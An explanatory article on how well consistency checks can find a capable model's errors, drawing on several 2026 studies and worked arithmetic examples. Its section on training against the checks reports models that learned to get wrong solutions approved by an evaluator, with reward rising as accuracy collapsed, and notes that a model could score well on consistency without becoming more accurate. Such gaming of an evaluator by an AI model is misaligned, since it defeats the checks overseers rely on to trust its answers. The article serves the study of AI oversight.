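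Free-form answers don't guarantee independent errors, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated unknown quantities, the errors in two estimates correlated at 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different ones. Faulty answer keys weren't the main cause of these correlations. The models tended to miss in the same direction, but they didn't necessarily give the same number. If one model's estimate is three times too high and another's is ten times too high, a tester can see that they disagree.

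The choice of second model also matters. Tan and colleagues compared a model with a much larger one, which could correct many of its errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on RewardBench, where they judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, but those of a leading model and a weaker open one correlated at only 0.07. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading models. Six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44, so together they provided about as much evidence as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9 independent judges.

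A weaker model may therefore be a more independent checker, but it is also wrong more often. Suppose a strong model makes 50 errors on 1,000 questions, and a weak checker makes 250 errors that are independent of the strong model's. If the two models never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on about 288 questions. These include all 50 of the strong model's errors, so the strong model is wrong in only about one in six disagreements.

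If a second strong model also made 50 errors, 22 of them identical to the first model's, the two would disagree on about 56 questions. The first model would be wrong on half of these, but the comparison would miss the 22 errors they share. When people can't work out the right answers themselves, a weak checker produces many more disagreements than they can resolve, while a strong one leaves more errors undetected.

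## What would each pattern mean for finding a superhuman model's blind spots?

Consistency checks can help people find a superhuman model's blind spots only where its errors come with contradictions. If the contradictions are concentrated in a few subjects, a tester can find those subjects without an answer key. If they are spread evenly across subjects, the tester learns that the model makes mistakes but little about where. If the model gives the same wrong answer each time, asking again won't reveal the error, and a logical check will reveal it only if it conflicts with the model's other answers.

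### How many tests does it take to see a contradiction?

Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the checks a tester could run, and the failures are spread evenly across 50 subjects of equal size. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent checks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994, so the tester needs about 3,000 checks. Those would produce about three failures on average. Chance alone would decide which subjects the failures came from, so the tester would learn almost nothing about where the model is weak.

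Now suppose the same failures all lie in one of the 50 subjects, which makes up 2% of the inputs. The overall failure rate is still 0.1%, but the rate in that subject is 0.1% / 2% = 5%. Testing 59 inputs from that subject gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

Concentrated failures save no work for a tester who doesn't know which subject to test, because 59 tests in each of 50 subjects add up to 2,950. The saving comes after the first failure. Another 59 tests in the same subject have a 95% chance of finding a second failure if failures are concentrated there, but only about a 6% chance if they occur evenly. Finding ten failures would take about 10,000 tests on average if they occur evenly and about 1,200 if they are concentrated, with 1,000 for the first failure and 180 for the other nine. Guided search in chess found more severe failures than random sampling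 for the same reason.

If contradictions are uneven but become rarer by the same factor everywhere, a tester can map them using a weaker model, which fails more often and so needs fewer tests. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, after proportional shrinkage the strong model still contradicted itself three times as often on hard questions as on easy ones, just like the weak model. But the weak model's map would be misleading if the strong model's contradictions had concentrated or turned into stable errors, so the tester would still need to run some checks on the strong model.

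### When does a check expose an error?

Blind spots are harder to find than these calculations suggest, because a model consistently gives the same wrong answer there. Even if it gives a different answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 samples of that question for a 95% chance of seeing a different answer.

Reasoning before answering may make the remaining errors harder to find by resampling. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else, and took eight answers to each problem. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, in both models and on all five tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model had answered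 wrongly at least twice in each setting.

Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. The models therefore had fewer errors left, but those errors agreed with each other more often. (A tester might still notice some of them, because the measure ignores any right answers among the eight samples.)

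Logical checks can expose an error that a model repeats every time, but only if the wrong answer conflicts with the model's answers to linked questions. The tester knows that the true answers to the whole set satisfy a relation Q, and the model fails the check exactly when its answers do not.

For example, the negation check tests whether a model's probabilities that a bill passes and that it fails add up to 100%. The true probabilities do, so if the model's errors are e₁ and e₂, its probabilities add up to 100% + e₁ + e₂, and the check exposes an error exactly when e₁ + e₂ is not zero. If the real chance of passage is 40% and the model answers 60% to both questions, the errors are +20 and 0 points, and the model fails the check. If it answers 60% and 40%, the errors are +20 and −20 points, which cancel, so the model passes although both answers are wrong.

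The same condition applies to beliefs about facts. Take two invented models that both name Sydney as the capital of Australia:

| Question | True answer | Model that fails the check | Model that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| Which state or territory is Sydney in? | New South Wales | New South Wales | New South Wales |
| Which state or territory is the capital in? | Australian Capital Territory | Australian Capital Territory | New South Wales |

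Someone who knows no geography can see that one of the models has made a mistake, because its answers conflict. It answered that Sydney is the capital and is in New South Wales, but also that the capital is in the Australian Capital Territory. The last answer is correct, and the mistake is detectable only because that answer contradicts the others. The other model got the last question wrong in a way that fits its mistake about the capital, so its answers are consistent.

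A correct answer to a linked question does not always show that a model has the original fact right. If the tester asks whether Australia's capital is in the southern hemisphere, both models will correctly say yes. Sydney and Canberra are both south of the equator, so a model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital can give the same answer as one that correctly names Canberra.

Asking more linked questions helps if the model answers some of them without relying on the false belief. Suppose each answer has an independent 80% chance of sharing the error, and any answer that doesn't share it causes a conflict. Ten questions would expose the error 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of the time. But a model that works out every answer from its false belief will pass however many questions the tester asks. Better reasoning could therefore make some false beliefs harder to find, because the model would apply them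 more thoroughly.

Logical checks can still reveal errors that real models repeat, as when GPT-5.1's forecasts for sets of alternative outcomes didn't add up to 100%.

### A better model whose errors are harder to find

When a model improves mainly on questions where its answers vary, resampling becomes worse at finding its remaining errors. Suppose two models answer each of 100 questions several times. An answer is stable if the model gives it every time. Otherwise, the model's most common answer counts as its answer.

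| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 60 | 85 |
| Stable and wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Unstable and right | 5 | 1 |
| Unstable and wrong | 25 | 4 |
| All errors | 35 | 14 |
| Chance that a stable answer is wrong | 10/70 ≈ 14% | 10/95 ≈ 11% |
| Share of errors that the check flags | 25/35 ≈ 71% | 4/14 ≈ 29% |

Model B makes fewer than half as many errors as Model A, and its stable answers are slightly more likely to be correct. But the check flags only 29% of Model B's errors, compared with 71% of Model A's. If an expert corrected every flagged answer, both models would have 10 errors left. Nearly all of Model B's advantage is on questions where the check would have caught Model A's mistakes.

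Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted the same four kinds of answer in real models. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and calculations based on financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as by rewording it, translating it or reordering the options. For each kind of alteration, they compared the original answer with the answers to three altered versions and scored the agreement from 0 to 1. The table counts answers as consistent if their agreement score was at least 0.8.

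| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 |

Inconsistency was a useful warning, since 34% of inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 5.8% of consistent ones. But it flagged only 40% of the errors (801 of 2,014). Raising the threshold to perfect consistency reduced the undetected errors only from 5.24% to 5.05% of all answers.

These models resemble Model B more than Model A. But the study doesn't include a weaker model, so it can't show whether the share of errors that inconsistency reveals has fallen over time. The counts are large, but they come from only 800 questions, each appearing about 29 times on average, so they are less precise than they look.

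### Ranking models and locating their errors

A check can rank models correctly without showing which of their answers are wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and a strong one gets 100 wrong, and a check flags 200 of the weak model's answers and 50 of the strong model's. Counting flags ranks the two models correctly. But if 80 of the weak model's flagged answers and 5 of the strong model's are wrong, then flagged answers are wrong 40% of the time in the weak model and 10% in the strong one. Unflagged answers are wrong at the same rates, so the flags don't help anyone decide which answers to distrust.

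Some of the most encouraging evidence for consistency checks concerns how well they rank models. Paleka and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of up to 0.92 between how much forecasters contradicted themselves and their Brier scores. That correlation uses only each forecaster's averages on the two measures, so it doesn't show that a forecaster's contradictory predictions are its inaccurate ones. A tester looking for one model's errors needs evidence that compares the model's answers question by question, or at least subject by subject.

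Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, made both kinds of comparison on the same data. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to produce something with a particular property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. They also measured how often each model repeated doctor-confirmed mistakes in medical advice.

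The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes (p = 0.036), so ranking models by consistency would have favoured the wrong ones. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within each model, consistency didn't predict where the model would make more mistakes (p = 0.66). But this second estimate is imprecise (0.15, with a standard error of 0.33), so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. The ranking result is also uncertain, because it became much weaker without one of the 12 tests. A model that approves of everything it writes would also score as consistent, and the researchers say they can't fully separate that tendency from consistency.

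Comparisons of individual questions suggest that consistency helps locate errors, but not very reliably. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 members of a graduate computer science course sampled three GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. A model's majority answer was more likely to be right when its samples agreed more often, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. They were lower on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, than on competition mathematics, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

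When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on these questions, but not more accurate. The course members wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, though Ding saw the same pattern in a smaller repeat with fixed versions. All these models are now old.

The results were better in medicine. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts, mainly from consistency, whether a model's cancer treatment recommendation is right. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers could detect 40% of the errors without human labels, the same share as in the finance study.

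Finding weak subjects can be as difficult as finding wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues report the number of errors on each of their four tests and how many of them were consistent. From these figures it is possible to work out how often each test produced errors that inconsistency revealed:

| Test | Answers that were wrong | Answers that were wrong and inconsistent | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
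| Financial analyst exam, level 1 | 7.9% | 4.1% | 48% |
| Financial analyst exam, level 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 58% |
| Market technician exam | 9.1% | 3.6% | 60% |
| Calculations from financial tables | 9.0% | 1.5% | 83% |

On the calculations, the models were wrong about as often as on the two harder exams but made far fewer inconsistent errors. A tester who counted only inconsistent errors would think calculations were the models' strongest subject. Counting all inconsistent answers might change that result, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how many right answers were inconsistent on each test. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the consistent errors. Still, contradictions were a poor guide to where these models made the most mistakes.

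### False alarms

Two thirds of the inconsistent answers in the finance study were correct (1,577 of 2,378). The check may still have worked in these cases, since the model could have answered one of the altered versions incorrectly. But an expert who reviewed only the original answers would have found no error in most of the ones the check flagged.

False alarms become a bigger problem as real contradictions become rarer. Suppose a model contradicts itself in 0.1% of tests, and another 0.5% are faulty because a rewording changed the meaning and both answers are right. In 3,000 tests, the tester would see about three real contradictions and 15 false ones. If the faulty tests were all in one subject, the results would suggest a weakness there that doesn't exist. Ambiguity and indifference can mislead testers in the same way.

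Two conflicting forecasts can both be right if people act on them. Publishing a 70% chance of a bank run might frighten enough customers to make that forecast accurate, and publishing a 5% chance might reassure them enough to make that one accurate. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks don't allow for such cases.

They designed their checks so that every failure would be a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors. They expect that, as models improve, testers may have to use looser checks and have people or trusted models review the failures. This could work even for answers that people can't grade, because a reviewer only needs to decide whether the two questions are related in the way the check assumes. Reviewing becomes difficult when the reviewer doesn't understand the questions either.

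### Training against the checks

A check stops being good evidence if developers train the model to pass it. Suppose they trained Model A to give its most common answer every time. Its 30 unstable answers would all become stable, leaving 65 right and 35 wrong. The model would make the same number of errors as before, but resampling would find none of them. Judged by consistency alone, it would look better than Model B, which makes 14 errors.

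*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a similar gap in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on competition problems. Rewarding majority answers raised agreement between the model's answers much faster than rewarding correct ones did, but accuracy didn't rise to match.

A small number of known answers may prevent the worst outcome, in which a model learns to get wrong solutions approved. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator answers questions about a model's solutions, and its answers determine the reward. After long training, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved, so the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. When the researchers supplied the correct answers for 1% or 10% of the problems, training remained stable.

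This is encouraging for subjects where experts can still work out some of the answers. Where they can't, developers would have to take the known answers from other subjects, and those might not protect the model from errors in this one. A model that avoids a general collapse could also still make stable errors on particular questions.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without becoming more accurate. They suggest having a second program invent new checks that the model is likely to fail. It would be simpler to use some kinds of check only for testing, not training, since ArbitrageForecaster's gains didn't reliably carry over to other relations. Leaving only individual questions out of training wouldn't be enough, because the model could still learn to satisfy the relation being tested.

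### Validating checks with hidden answer keys

Researchers can test a consistency check on subjects that have trusted answer keys. Testers search for errors without seeing the keys, and the researchers then use the keys to count how many errors the testers found and how many of their flags were false alarms. The researchers can also see whether the subjects with the most contradictions also have the most errors.

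Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this with a small set of graded answers before relying on consistency in a new field. They also want developers to report how many of the answers that pass the check are wrong. If experts graded 200 passing answers and found 12 errors, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 10%. That estimate is precise enough to show that many errors remain, but not to rank subjects with similar error rates.

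The most relevant subjects for such a test are those where a model is better than people but an answer key exists. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses the example of gender prediction, where human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. Their consistency would have been a very poor guide to their accuracy. The paper's method looks for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. It made better use of the model's ability than prompting with the human labels did.

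The same method did no better than guessing when the right answer depended on an arbitrary preference. The researchers asked which of two poems was better, but counted the one that mentioned the sun as correct. Judgments about quality can be perfectly consistent without following that rule, so consistency alone isn't enough to identify it.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why success on ordinary tests may not carry over. They studied methods for getting true answers from a model without labels for the task, rather than checks that flag errors, but several of these methods also rely on consistency. One looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation.

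Truth has this property, but so do other things, such as whether a particular person would agree with the statement. When Canavan and colleagues added a character's opinion to mathematics problems, performance got worse. On political claims, most methods identified the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the claim was true.

A model that always reported what experts believe could pass every logical check if those beliefs were consistent. This makes the checks hard to validate. They would appear to work on a subject with an answer key, because the experts' beliefs would usually match the key. But on a question that the experts had all got wrong, the model would repeat their mistake and still pass.

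Errors may also be much rarer in practice than in the validation test, which would make a larger share of a consistency check's flags false alarms. Canavan and colleagues tested this problem with sets of computer commands that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Suppose a check flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If 35% of the answers are wrong, 87% of the flags point to real errors. That share falls to 11% if only 1% of the answers are wrong, even though the check flags right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

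Finally, validation tests normally use questions with definite answers, but some real questions have none. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements about what governments ought to do. A good method would have produced confident answers about the mathematics and uncertain ones about the politics. None of the methods, alone or combined, did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models without step-by-step reasoning, so newer models might do better.

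Subjects with answer keys are also the easiest for developers to train and test their models on. Developers may already have fixed the errors a check would find there, while similar errors remain in subjects without a key. A successful validation would then provide little evidence about those other subjects.

Questions about the future avoid part of this problem, because nobody can train a model on answers that don't exist yet. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that will resolve by 2028. If researchers save each model's forecasts now, they can later see whether the contradictory ones were less accurate than the rest.
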